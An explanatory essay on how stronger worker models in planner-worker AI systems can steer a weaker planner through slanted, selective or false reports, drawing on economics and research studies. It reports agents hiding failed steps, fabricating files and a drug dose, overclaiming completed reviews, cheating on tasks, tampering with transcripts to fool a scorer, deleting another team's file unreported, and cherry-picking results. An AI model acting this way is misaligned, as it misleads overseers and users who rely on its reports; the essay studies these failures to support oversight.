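# Strong worker models steering a weak planner through their reports

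## How a planner depends on its workers' reports

Many AI systems divide a large task among several language models. One model, the planner, breaks the task into parts, gives each part to a worker model, and uses the workers' reports to decide what to do next. (Engineers more often call these models the orchestrator and its subagents.) The planner has all the authority but often has very little of the information. If the workers are more capable than the planner, they may end up making the plan themselves. This is a safety problem as well as an engineering one, because a developer may have put the weaker model in charge specifically to keep the stronger models from making the decisions.

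Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from the AI company that makes the Claude models, recommends a planner with workers as the starting point for most uses. Such teams can be very large. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a run in which one lead and 999 helpers, all on the same model, reproduced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. But Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several companies' systems, a single agent frequently did better work than a planner with workers, often faster and for less money. The company still advises delegation when one model's performance drops under the volume of material, when tasks can run in parallel, or when a single agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions.

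### The delegation loop

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the loop for a planner that does none of the work itself. At each step, the planner can either finish with a final answer or delegate. To delegate, it writes a brief containing an instruction, selected background, a set of tools, and the name of the model that will do the job. The harness, the software that runs the models and passes messages between them, starts a worker as the brief specifies. The worker reads files, runs commands or searches the web, possibly for a long time. When it stops, it sends back a report, typically a concise summary with any relevant files, plus error messages if something failed. The planner adds the report to what it already has and chooses again.

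The planner's next state is s′ = δ(s, a, o), where s is its current state, a is the delegation it has just made and o is the worker's report. The formula has no term for what the worker observed. If two workers found different things in the same files but wrote identical reports, the planner would have no grounds for treating the two cases differently.

After a planner receives its workers' reports, it still has to combine them. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well a model manages workers over 258 rounds of office-style tasks, and it scores only the planner's combined answer. A planner can still fail a round if it passes on correct reports without fitting them together.

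### What the planner never sees

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, illustrates how little information usually passes between a planner and its workers. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that the planner ordinarily passes down only the text of its brief. The worker also starts with its own instructions and the project's standing notes, but it doesn't see the planner's conversation or earlier results. The planner receives only the worker's final message, not its tool calls or their results.

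Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives illustrative numbers for one such exchange. A user asks for research into how a program handles session timeouts, followed by a fix. The planner writes a brief of 120 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The worker reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a report of 420 tokens. The planner then writes the fix from that report, without opening the files. The full record is everything the worker did and saw. The report is a selection from that record, here about a fifteenth as long as the files alone.

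Engineers want this compression. OpenAI's *Subagents*, which describes the same design in the company's Codex programming agent, explains that a model becomes less reliable as logs, search results and dead ends fill its conversation. It therefore recommends that the main agent keep the requirements and decisions while workers return summaries. But this makes the planner a bottleneck. A worker checking security may find a flaw that is relevant to another worker's analysis, and the planner has to recognise the connection from a summary. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs. Claude Code also lets workers start their own workers, by default up to three layers below the planner, so the planner may be reading a summary of other summaries.

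Claude Code has ways around this bottleneck. The planner can resume a finished worker, which still has its full history, and ask it a follow-up question, though the answer is another report from the same worker. The harness also stores each worker's transcript in a separate file, so the full record survives even though the planner does not receive it. Before the planner reads a report, the harness scans it for text that imitates the harness's own commands or a new turn in the conversation. Anthropic states that this scan never removes or rewords what the worker wrote. The scan guards against forged instructions but does not protect the planner from a one-sided summary.

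The Fermat run had much better protection than this. The helpers logged their work in a database that the whole team could read, and an automatic grader checked every proof. The lead therefore did not have to rely on a helper's claim that a statement was proved, but few planning decisions can be checked by such a grader.

### Weak planners and strong workers

"Weak" and "strong" compare two models on a particular task. The capability gap is how much better the workers are than the planner at that task, including at judging the reports. A model can be good at splitting up a job but poor at noticing that a worker's conclusion does not follow from its evidence.

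A planner's general ability is a poor guide to the gap between it and its workers. In the benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, the planner can read only text, so it must send images to a worker running Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model. Claude Fable 5 was the best of the twelve planners they tested, passing 192 rounds, while Gemma passed 146 when it took the planner's place. Fable still had to rely on Gemma for anything in a picture. That gap is due to access and would close if the planner could open images. The weakness that matters most here is a planner's inability to tell what a file's contents mean for its plan, even when it can open the file.

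The usual reasons for putting a weaker model in charge are cost and speed. The planner runs at every step and reads every report, so a small one saves money and time, and the system pays for a large model only where a subtask needs it. Developers have trained small planners for this job. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes one with 8 billion parameters that directs much larger models, and *Maestro* (2026) describes one with 4 billion that calls on its experts sparingly. A developer may also prefer, out of caution, to leave decisions with an older, smaller model whose behavior it knows from long testing, while a newer and less familiar model does the hard work. This last reason fails if the workers' reports determine the planner's decisions, since the familiar model would then only be approving the unfamiliar one's choices.

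Commercial coding tools mostly favor a strong planner with weaker workers. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends sending side tasks to cheaper models, and when Claude Code is connected directly to Anthropic's service, its built-in search worker never runs on a more expensive model than the main session does. But users can choose a model for each worker, and one of Anthropic's code examples assigns a more capable model to strict security reviews. Someone who runs the main session on a cheap model and follows that example has a weak planner with a strong worker, at least during the review.

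### Steering, honest advice and error

In an invented example used throughout, a planner is improving a piece of software and must choose between rewriting and repairing a module that keeps failing. Rewriting is the better choice in 30% of such cases and repair in the other 70%, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. The planner cannot tell which kind of case it has, so it sends a stronger worker to investigate. The worker reads the code, runs the tests and reports back with a recommendation. Probably without meaning to, the developer has tended to give this worker higher marks for investigations that end in a rewrite.

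Without a report, the planner should always repair, which would be right in 70 cases out of 100. If it understood the full record each time, it would be right in all 100, rewriting in 30 of them. If it always rewrote, it would be right in only 30.

A worker steers the planner when its reports move the plan towards what suits the worker and away from what the planner, with the same aims, would have chosen if it had understood the full record. Comparing the final plan with the planner's plan before the report would not identify steering, because good advice changes plans too. Suppose the worker finds that the module stores its data in a format that cannot support a feature the user needs. It recommends a rewrite, and the planner drops its plan to repair the module. The worker's grade goes up, but its advice is still honest because the planner would have made the same choice on the full record.

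Now suppose the worker blames the module for a failure that an outdated library caused, and therefore recommends a rewrite. The plan is wrong and the worker benefits, but this may be a simple mistake. Or suppose the worker finds five defects, learns that a small patch would fix them all, and reports the defects without mentioning the patch. Every sentence in the report is true, but the planner rewrites a module it would otherwise have repaired. This is steering if the omission is part of a pattern that follows how the worker is graded. Omission alone is weak evidence of steering, since any 420-token report on 6,100 tokens of files leaves out nearly everything. The definition also doesn't require intent. The slant can come from training or from a narrow assignment, as with a myopic worker, one whose goals don't extend beyond its current short task.

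Telling steering from error usually takes many cases, and the error rates have to be compared separately for modules that need rewriting and modules that need repair. If 30 modules need rewriting and 70 need repair, and the planner always follows a worker that errs at random in 10% of investigations, it will repair 3 of the 30 and rewrite 7 of the 70. It ends up rewriting 34 modules instead of 30, although nobody has steered it, because there are more repair cases to get wrong. If the planner instead wrongly rewrites 40% of the modules that need repair and wrongly repairs 2% of those that need rewriting, the reports are biased toward rewriting. Even then, the worker might just be bad at estimating repairs. A developer could test for that by changing the grading and seeing whether the bias changes with it.

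All of this assumes that someone knows the right answer, meaning what the planner would have chosen with full understanding. A researcher cannot learn this by giving a weak planner the whole transcript, because the planner may not understand it. Instead, the researcher can use tasks with known answers, as in this invented case, or have a more capable reader judge the record by the planner's aims.

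### Formal and real authority

In the rewrite-or-repair case, the harness lets the planner decide whether to order a rewrite, and the planner is free to ignore any report. The worker might still control the outcome. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

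Their model has a boss, a subordinate and several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates. The boss learns what all the projects are worth with probability p, and the subordinate does so with probability q. Learning costs each of them effort. If the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If she is not, she will not pick blindly, because at least one project would do her serious harm. But she will accept the subordinate's proposal if he has one, since his favourite is worth αB to her on average. The number α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests agree. Before the cost of learning, her expected payoff is

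pB + (1 − p)qαB.

The second term covers the cases where she rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal, so he in effect decides, which happens with probability (1 − p)q. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.9, he decides 72% of the time, she decides 20% of the time, and in the remaining 8% neither of them knows anything and nothing happens. She could always overrule him, but she knows so little that accepting his proposal is her best move. Her expected payoff depends on α, and falls from 0.92B with perfectly shared interests to about 0.42B when α is 0.3.

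A weak planner resembles a boss who can learn only with great effort, so p stays low. Overload lowers p further. Aghion and Tirole point out that a boss with too many activities to supervise loses effective control over them, and Claude Code allows twenty workers to run at once by default. Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify instantly and without effort, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. A log from a test that the planner can rerun is close to hard information, while "this module is beyond saving" is soft. The capability gap affects which information is hard, because a log that the planner cannot interpret is soft for that planner, however complete it is.

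A language model acting as planner can be worse off than this boss, who either learns everything or knows that she has learned nothing. A planner that only partly understands a report may approve a bad proposal, or overrule a good one, with complete confidence. But the planner in the example has an advantage over the boss, which is a sensible default. If it knew that its worker recommended rewriting whatever the code was like, it would ignore the worker, choose repair, and be right 70% of the time. The worker gains real authority only if its recommendations seem to depend on what it found.

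## Why a worker's report may be slanted

A worker's report may wrongly favor a rewrite because the worker is hiding a failure, because it learned a habit in training, or because it has an aim of its own. The planner might read the same words in each case, but the explanations differ in whether they require the worker to have a goal beyond its current task.

### Hidden failures, habits and aims

Suppose the worker tries to run the module's tests and the test program won't start. It reads part of the code, guesses that the tests would have failed, and reports that they did. A worker could hide the failure this way just because it tends to make its current assignment look finished, even if it has no goal for what the planner does with the report.

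A worker may also slant its reports out of habit, without any motive to mislead. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. If the graders mostly see final reports, a confident report can score well whether or not the model did the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, point out that real work takes more effort as tasks get harder, while claiming to have done it still takes little. The habit could also form without grading mistakes. If the training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports, the scores never distinguish doing the work from claiming it, and the difference appears only later, on harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims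 by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Bad data may be another cause. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1–5% of the data was enough to trigger dishonesty across domains.

A worker may slant its report out of habit, without pursuing a goal. In the running example, it recommends rewrites because such reports scored well in the past, even if nobody is grading it now.

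A worker with an aim of its own writes its report to influence what the planner does next. For example, it might recommend a rewrite because that would put its own code into the finished product. Nearly all such aims extend beyond the current task, since the worker achieves them only after the planner has acted. One exception is a preference for less work, which a worker can satisfy by reporting whatever ends the investigation soonest. These aims are also the hardest to correct for, because the worker could change its reports once the planner began to discount them. A fixed habit is easier to correct for, since a planner that knew about it could discount the worker's advice accordingly.

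### Why a myopic worker can still bend the plan

A developer could try to prevent long-range aims by making every worker myopic, for instance by scoring it only on its own subtask. Even if this worked, workers could still hide failures or slant reports out of habit, since neither requires looking ahead.

Those are enough to distort a long plan, because the planner carries each worker's slant into later decisions. Suppose the software has ten failing modules, three of which need rewriting, and the planner sends a new worker to each. If the planner errs at the same rates as in the earlier biased-report case (40% of repair cases and 2% of rewrite cases), it will rewrite 5.7 modules on average instead of 3. No worker knows about the other nine modules or has any goal for the software as a whole. The errors mostly favor rewriting because all the workers learned the same habit.

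Leaving out failures also biases the planner toward its current plan, because bad news is often what leads it to change course. If each of ten steps has an independent 10% chance of failing without being reported, there is a 65% chance that the finished plan relies on at least one failed step.

Myopia could even remove a reason for honesty, because a worker that disregards future dealings with the planner has no incentive to protect its reputation. This argument rests only on incentives, and current models may not respond to reputation in this way.

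### Upward deception

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested for hidden failures directly. The name comes from research on human organizations, in which subordinates sometimes conceal bad news from their superiors. Guo and colleagues write g for the goal, τ for the agent's full record and R for its final report. A function Φ takes the value 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

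Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

which means that the report looks like a success although the execution was a failure. The definition does not require intent. It also leaves out slant that involves no failure. A worker that lists five defects and omits the patch that would fix them all has completed its investigation, so both sides equal 1.

The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks that involved reading, finding or downloading documents in fields such as medicine, law and economics. In every task something ordinary went wrong, such as a broken tool or a nonexistent file. The instructions never encouraged lying. GPT-5, one of the models tested, judged whether each final response disclosed the problem.

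| Obstacle | Behavior measured | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken file reader | Answers without reporting the failure | GPT-4.1, 27.5% | Kimi-k2, 97.5% | 62.5% |
| File lacks the needed information | Answers without reporting the gap | Llama 3.1, 55.0% | Kimi-k2, 90.0% | 76.4% |
| Unreadable file with a similar one nearby | Uses the similar file without saying so | Llama 3.1, 2.5% | GLM-4.5, 90.0% | 53.6% |
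| No download tool | Does not report the failed download | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30.0% | Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, 97.5% | 72.1% |
| Document does not exist online | Does not report the failed download | GPT-5, 0% | DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, 82.5% | 60.7% |

In the download tasks, some models wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and analyzed it as though it were real. The judge counted any hint that a file was a placeholder as honest disclosure. Even so, models passed off invented files as real in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and 45% of those with a nonexistent document. GPT-5 often wrote such files too but usually labeled them as synthetic. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's specific training against deception probably explains this. That training did not carry over to the broken file reader, where GPT-5 left 62.5% of failures unreported.

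Misunderstanding cannot explain all of these cases. In one log, the agent searched for a drug dose, got the result "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose.

Guo and colleagues next varied the instructions for three of the more deceptive models. When they stopped requiring answers in a fixed format, unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, and by less for the other two. This matters for planners because developers often make workers fill in a fixed form so that software can process the result. A worker may be more likely to invent an answer if the form has no place for "I could not do this." Removing the follow-up task after a download also led models to admit more failures, but they did not fabricate fewer files.

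Telling models not to guess and to report problems promptly helped more than the paper's phrase "limited reductions" suggests. The rate fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2 and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5. For the conference version, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tried a dedicated tool for reporting failure. It cut unreported failures from 92.5% to 25% when the file reader was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), strict instructions also only partly reduced cheating on security tasks, from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models, and four models cheated more under some of the prompts.

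These experiments show that a model's reports can hide failures even when no one has instructed it to hide them. But Guo and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and those models reported to users, not to planners.

### Misreporting in current models

Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models in use in 2026, all with working tools. They asked each model to review between 100 and 519 files, few enough to fit in its working memory, and compared its final response with a log of what it had opened. A file counted as read if the model had read a single distinctive line of it. In 67.9% of runs, the model left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the response either claimed to be complete or did not mention the gap. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more likely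 to disclose the gap.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 77%, but their readers knew the review was partial.

These rates do not carry over to ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. Other measurements are much more encouraging. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, which found that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 gave a misleading response in 40 of its 100 runs in the file-review tests. Newer models may well have become more honest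 in the situations their developers test but still be unreliable when they report on long, tedious work.

Cheating rates vary even more between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and notes that the seven models with the lowest rates were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic.

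An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut can still report it honestly, but often it doesn't. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

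Low rates in tests may also make the models look better than they are. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Anthropic gives little indication of how the model would have behaved otherwise.

### Reports to another model

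None of these figures measures what a worker tells a planner. A further experiment by Smyth and colleagues comes closest. They ran the same reviews 1,200 times with six of the models, requiring the main agent to delegate in half of the runs and forbidding delegation in the other half.

Delegation improved the work. The average share of files opened rose from 87% to 97%, agents reported 70% of the planted defects instead of 50%, and incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. Misleading responses fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. However, 93.8% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 80.7% without delegation, so a user who received an incomplete review was even less likely to learn that it was incomplete.

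The experiment scored only the final response to the user, so it doesn't show whether a worker hid a gap from the planner or the planner received an honest report and dropped the caveat. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", so a worker's false claim could plausibly reach the user unchanged.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists twenty related failures in teams of agents, including one in which an agent declares a document unavailable without contacting the teammate that has it. In experiments that measure how a planner responds to a bad report, the researchers usually introduce the bad report themselves. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) plants a false claim, and in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) the researchers tell a worker to disregard a risk. Such experiments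 cannot show how often workers slant their reports unprompted.

A stronger worker might also be less likely to report failure. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, while the weaker one solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger agent's claims of success were still correct more often (80.7% against 44.9%). A planner would therefore do better to believe the stronger agent, but would get no warning of which claims were false. The two agents run on different models, so the difference in how often they declared failure may have nothing to do with capability.

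A worker's report may be more slanted when its claims are unlikely to be checked. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found false claims of success in 44–52% of cases in ordinary settings, but in only 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions. A planner that cannot interpret the evidence may not provide such a check.

### Error or deliberate steering

Much of the slant is probably plain error. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed mathematical proof, the runs that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form. The model may have recognized a familiar argument and never checked the version it was given. In those same responses, however, the model also claimed to have checked the proof line by line, so it misreported its work as well as making a mathematical mistake. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's findings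 from 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, also describes carelessness. The model skipped checks that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no deliberate underperformance or long-horizon strategic deception. This is evidence against hidden long-range aims but not proof, because Anthropic also rates the model among its most capable at completing covert side tasks.

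Some deception does look deliberate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception. The list covers only known incidents, so it can't show how often this happens. Another case is the 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Smyth and colleagues' account of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were trying to game a security test. They expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, so they tried out ways of tampering with the transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A planner that checked these agents' full transcripts instead of relying on their reports could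 still have been deceived.

But these agents were trying to get a better score on their current task. The same is true of the incident in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), where Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a security exercise. A worker can take extreme actions to complete its current assignment without aiming at anything after it.

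There appears to be no published case of a worker slanting its reports, without being told to, so that a planner's later decisions would serve the worker's own aim. A researcher could look for one by keeping the task and grading fixed, but telling the worker in half of the runs that it will carry out any rewrite itself and in the other half that a different model will. If the worker recommended rewriting more often when it expected to do the work itself, error or a fixed habit of favoring rewrites would not easily explain the difference.

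## How selective reporting changes the plan

A worker can change the plan without reporting anything false. Guo and colleagues caught agents inventing successes, but a worker with some real successes can leave out the failures. Suppose the worker in the running example builds a prototype of the rewritten module to show that a rewrite would work, and the prototype has a 50% chance of passing any given trial. The worker runs ten trials and reports three passes without mentioning the other seven trials. It will have at least three passes to report 94.5% of the time. A planner that thinks the worker ran only three trials sees three passes out of three, which this prototype would achieve only 12.5% of the time.

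Suppose the planner initially thinks the prototype is equally likely to be sound, passing every trial, or unreliable, passing each trial with 50% probability. A report of three passes in three trials would raise its confidence that the prototype is sound from 50% to 89%. If the planner knew that the worker always runs ten trials and reports three passes whenever it can, the same report would raise its confidence only to 51%. The passes are real, so the planner would find nothing wrong by checking them in the logs unless it also learned how many trials the worker ran.

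### Selective results in practice

AI agents sometimes select results like this. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to improve on existing machine-learning methods. The agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed that they knew they were selecting results. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the task's scope.

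An agent may also select results because its user wants it to. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. The staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested removing the readings from unfavorable days. Agents also make it very easy to keep looking for a positive result. If a change has no effect and someone checks 20 independent measures of it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

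But some agents report against their own interest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote two research papers, and the researchers then read all the code and raw model calls. They found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, although seven of eleven people had predicted that the agent would cherry-pick or otherwise massage its results. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. Two papers are too few to outweigh the evidence from InnovationEval, but they show that selective reporting isn't inevitable.

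Careless reporting may be more common than selective reporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalyzed an AI judge's verdicts on 135 research papers by nine agents. The judge found selective reporting in only 5% of the relevant checks, but a mismatch between the paper and the code in 52%. The researchers then labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the 53 results that lacked support, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. One paper, for example, credited its new method with the score of the method it was meant to beat. Alfaqeeh and colleagues interpret this as poor record-keeping. Such errors would still mislead a planner, and a simple search of the agents' files for each reported number accepted 87–95% of the unsupported ones.

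### When silence counts as bad news

A planner might be able to infer what a worker has left out. Sanford Grossman (1981) and, independently, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that a receiver can treat silence as bad news in models where the sender can withhold facts but cannot lie.

Suppose the worker has run its prototype through ten tests and can prove the score. All scores from 0 to 10 are equally likely, and the worker tries to make the planner's estimate of the score as high as possible. If the worker doesn't report its score, the planner might assume the average, 5. A worker with a 6 or more would therefore reveal its score. The planner would then infer that an unreported score is between 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so workers with a 3, 4 or 5 would reveal theirs too. That leaves 0, 1 and 2, with an average of 1, so a worker with a 2 would reveal its score, and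 then so would a worker with a 1. After this process, which economists call unraveling, only a worker with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from revealing it.

The argument holds only if the worker loses nothing by disclosing its score, the planner can verify the score, and the planner knows the worker has one to disclose. The planner must also consider what silence implies about the score. If it doesn't, it will keep estimating a silent worker's score at 5. Workers with scores below 5 will then stay silent, and their true average is only 2.

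Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained that company managers often keep bad news to themselves because investors may not know whether a manager has any news, and a manager without news cannot prove it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the worker never got the tests to run. A planner that reasons correctly will then treat silence as a score of about 4.1, because many silent workers have no score. A worker with a score of 4 or less will therefore hide it. If the chance of having no score falls to 10%, only workers with a score of 2 or less gain from hiding it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point about witnesses, whose listeners may be unsure of both the facts and how much the witness knows.

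A planner that receives only a final message usually can't tell whether a worker that omits test results is hiding them or never ran the tests. A harness record showing that the tests ran would remove that doubt, even without the results. But the planner would also have to know which tests to ask about. In the earlier case of the five defects and the missing patch, the planner has no reason to suspect that a patch exists.

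### What a known bias costs the planner

A planner can still use biased reports if it knows how they are biased. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far an informed sender can influence a receiver who knows the sender's bias and reasons correctly about it. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible from a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report whatever the investigation finds.

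The rewrite-or-repair case has the same numbers. Before the worker sees any module, it commits to a reporting policy, a rule that determines what it will recommend given what it finds. The planner knows the policy. The worker wants as many rewrites as possible, and 30 of 100 modules need one. If it always told the truth, the planner would rewrite 30. It does better by recommending a rewrite for all 30 of these and for 3/7 of the 70 modules that need repair, which adds another 30. When the planner receives a recommendation to rewrite, the chance that the module needs it is

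0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

At even odds the planner has no reason to prefer either choice, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that it then takes the sender's preferred action. It therefore rewrites 60 modules, although it has the information that only 30 of the 100 need rewriting. If the worker exaggerated more often, the odds would drop below even and the planner would stop following the worker's advice to rewrite.

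The planner makes the right choice for all 40 modules it repairs and half of the 60 it rewrites, or 70 in total. It would also have made 70 right choices by repairing every module without a report.

| Worker's policy | Planner's belief about the worker | Modules rewritten | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | Correct | 30 | 100 |
| Makes no report | Correct | 0 | 70 |
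| Recommends rewriting when it is right and in 3/7 of other cases | Correct | 60 | 70 |
| Always recommends rewriting | Correct | 0 | 70 |
| Always recommends rewriting | Thinks it is honest | 100 | 30 |

No worker can get such a planner to rewrite more than 60 modules. The planner rewrites a module only when the odds that it needs rewriting are at least even, so at least half of the modules it rewrites must need it, and only 30 do. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much by committing to a policy as it would from any other form of communication. A worker that can change its report after seeing the module therefore can't do better than one that commits in advance, provided the planner reasons correctly.

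The limit depends on how many modules need rewriting and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 45 of the 100 modules needed rewriting, the worker could get 90 rewritten, because the planner would already be close to undecided. If instead a needless rewrite were three times as bad as a needless repair, the planner would want 75% confidence before rewriting, and the worker could get only 40 rewritten.

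A planner that knows the reporting policy and reasons correctly does at least as well on average with reports as without them, because it can ignore them. But the worker has still steered the planner, which needlessly rewrites 30 modules and would not have done so if it had understood the full record.

The planner does worse with a report than without one only if it misjudges the worker's reporting policy. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, the worker recommends a rewrite in all 30 that need one and in a share x of the other 70. A planner that trusts the worker completely is right in 100 − 70x cases. Until x reaches 3/7, this trust does no harm, since a planner that knew the policy would follow the same advice. When x is 0.7, the trusting planner is right 51 times and the planner that knows the policy is right 70 times. Too little trust also reduces accuracy, because a planner that ignores an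 honest worker is right 70 times instead of 100.

By this measure, even a fairly biased worker can be harmless. With the worker whose reports led the planner to wrongly rewrite 40% of repair cases and wrongly repair 2% of rewrite cases, the planner is right 71.4% of the time. That is slightly better than with no worker, though the developer has paid for a strong model and gained almost nothing.

A weak planner may also fail at the reasoning. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models on persuasion problems, many of which had known theoretical solutions. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 matched the theory closely enough for the researchers to use them. Both reason at length before answering, which a planner chosen for speed may not do.

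### Whether a trained model has a known policy

The theory assumes that decision-makers understand how the sender generated the information (Kamenica, 2019). A trained model meets part of this assumption quite well. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of commitment include a school's grading policy and a drug trial whose design the company must register in advance. A model with fixed parameters has a similar commitment, because given the same instructions and the same record, it will always produce each possible report with the same probability. Any reasoning it does about how to present a particular case is also part of this fixed policy.

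A worker's reporting policy may change with a new version of the model or when the planner words its brief differently. It may also depend on whether the model thinks someone is testing it, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.2.

The planner's bigger difficulty is learning the policy, which no one has written down. A developer could estimate it by giving the worker modules for which the right recommendation is known. If the worker recommends rewriting about 3/7 of the modules that need only repair, the developer would need to test about 94 such modules to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. The estimate might not hold for other kinds of software, and the planner would still have to receive it and use it correctly.

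The planner might instead try to learn from experience, but experience readily reveals only one kind of mistake. If it repairs a module that needed rewriting, the module keeps failing and the mistake becomes obvious. But when a module needed only a patch and the planner rewrites it, the new module works and the planner never learns that the patch would have been enough. A worker that exaggerates the need for rewrites could therefore build an excellent record. Models may also be poor at this kind of learning. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tests, among other things, whether models can infer an opponent's fixed strategy from its past moves, and attributes their weak play to broken links between observations, beliefs and actions.

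A worker could also describe its own reporting policy, for example by writing, "I recommend a rewrite whenever I find more than three defects." Most research on models as persuaders, including *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), assumes that the persuader is committed to a policy from the start. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuader instead explains during the conversation how its statements depend on what it knows. Describing its policy would help an honest worker, but the description is part of the report, and nothing forces the worker to follow the stated policy.

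Real reports are also not limited to one of two words. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that the standard solution assumes a limited set of signals, while a sender using ordinary language can write anything. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum post about persuasive AI, the economist Tadepalli doubts that anyone could list all the possible states of the world in most real cases. So a developer should not expect to find a worker that exaggerates in exactly 3/7 of cases. The argument that a planner can safely receive biased reports if it understands the bias does not depend on that number, but a weak planner is especially unlikely to understand the bias of a stronger worker.

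### Conclusions without the evidence

Reports can lose important information even when the worker has no bias. Suppose the worker is 70% sure that the module's storage format is causing the failures, but reports simply that it is the cause. The planner then treats this as settled. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described this process among people in organizations and called it uncertainty absorption. Someone passes on an inference without the evidence behind it, so the next person cannot see how uncertain it was. If a plan depends on three independent findings, each 70% likely to be true, there is only a 34% chance that all three are true, but a planner that received them as plain facts would not see the risk.

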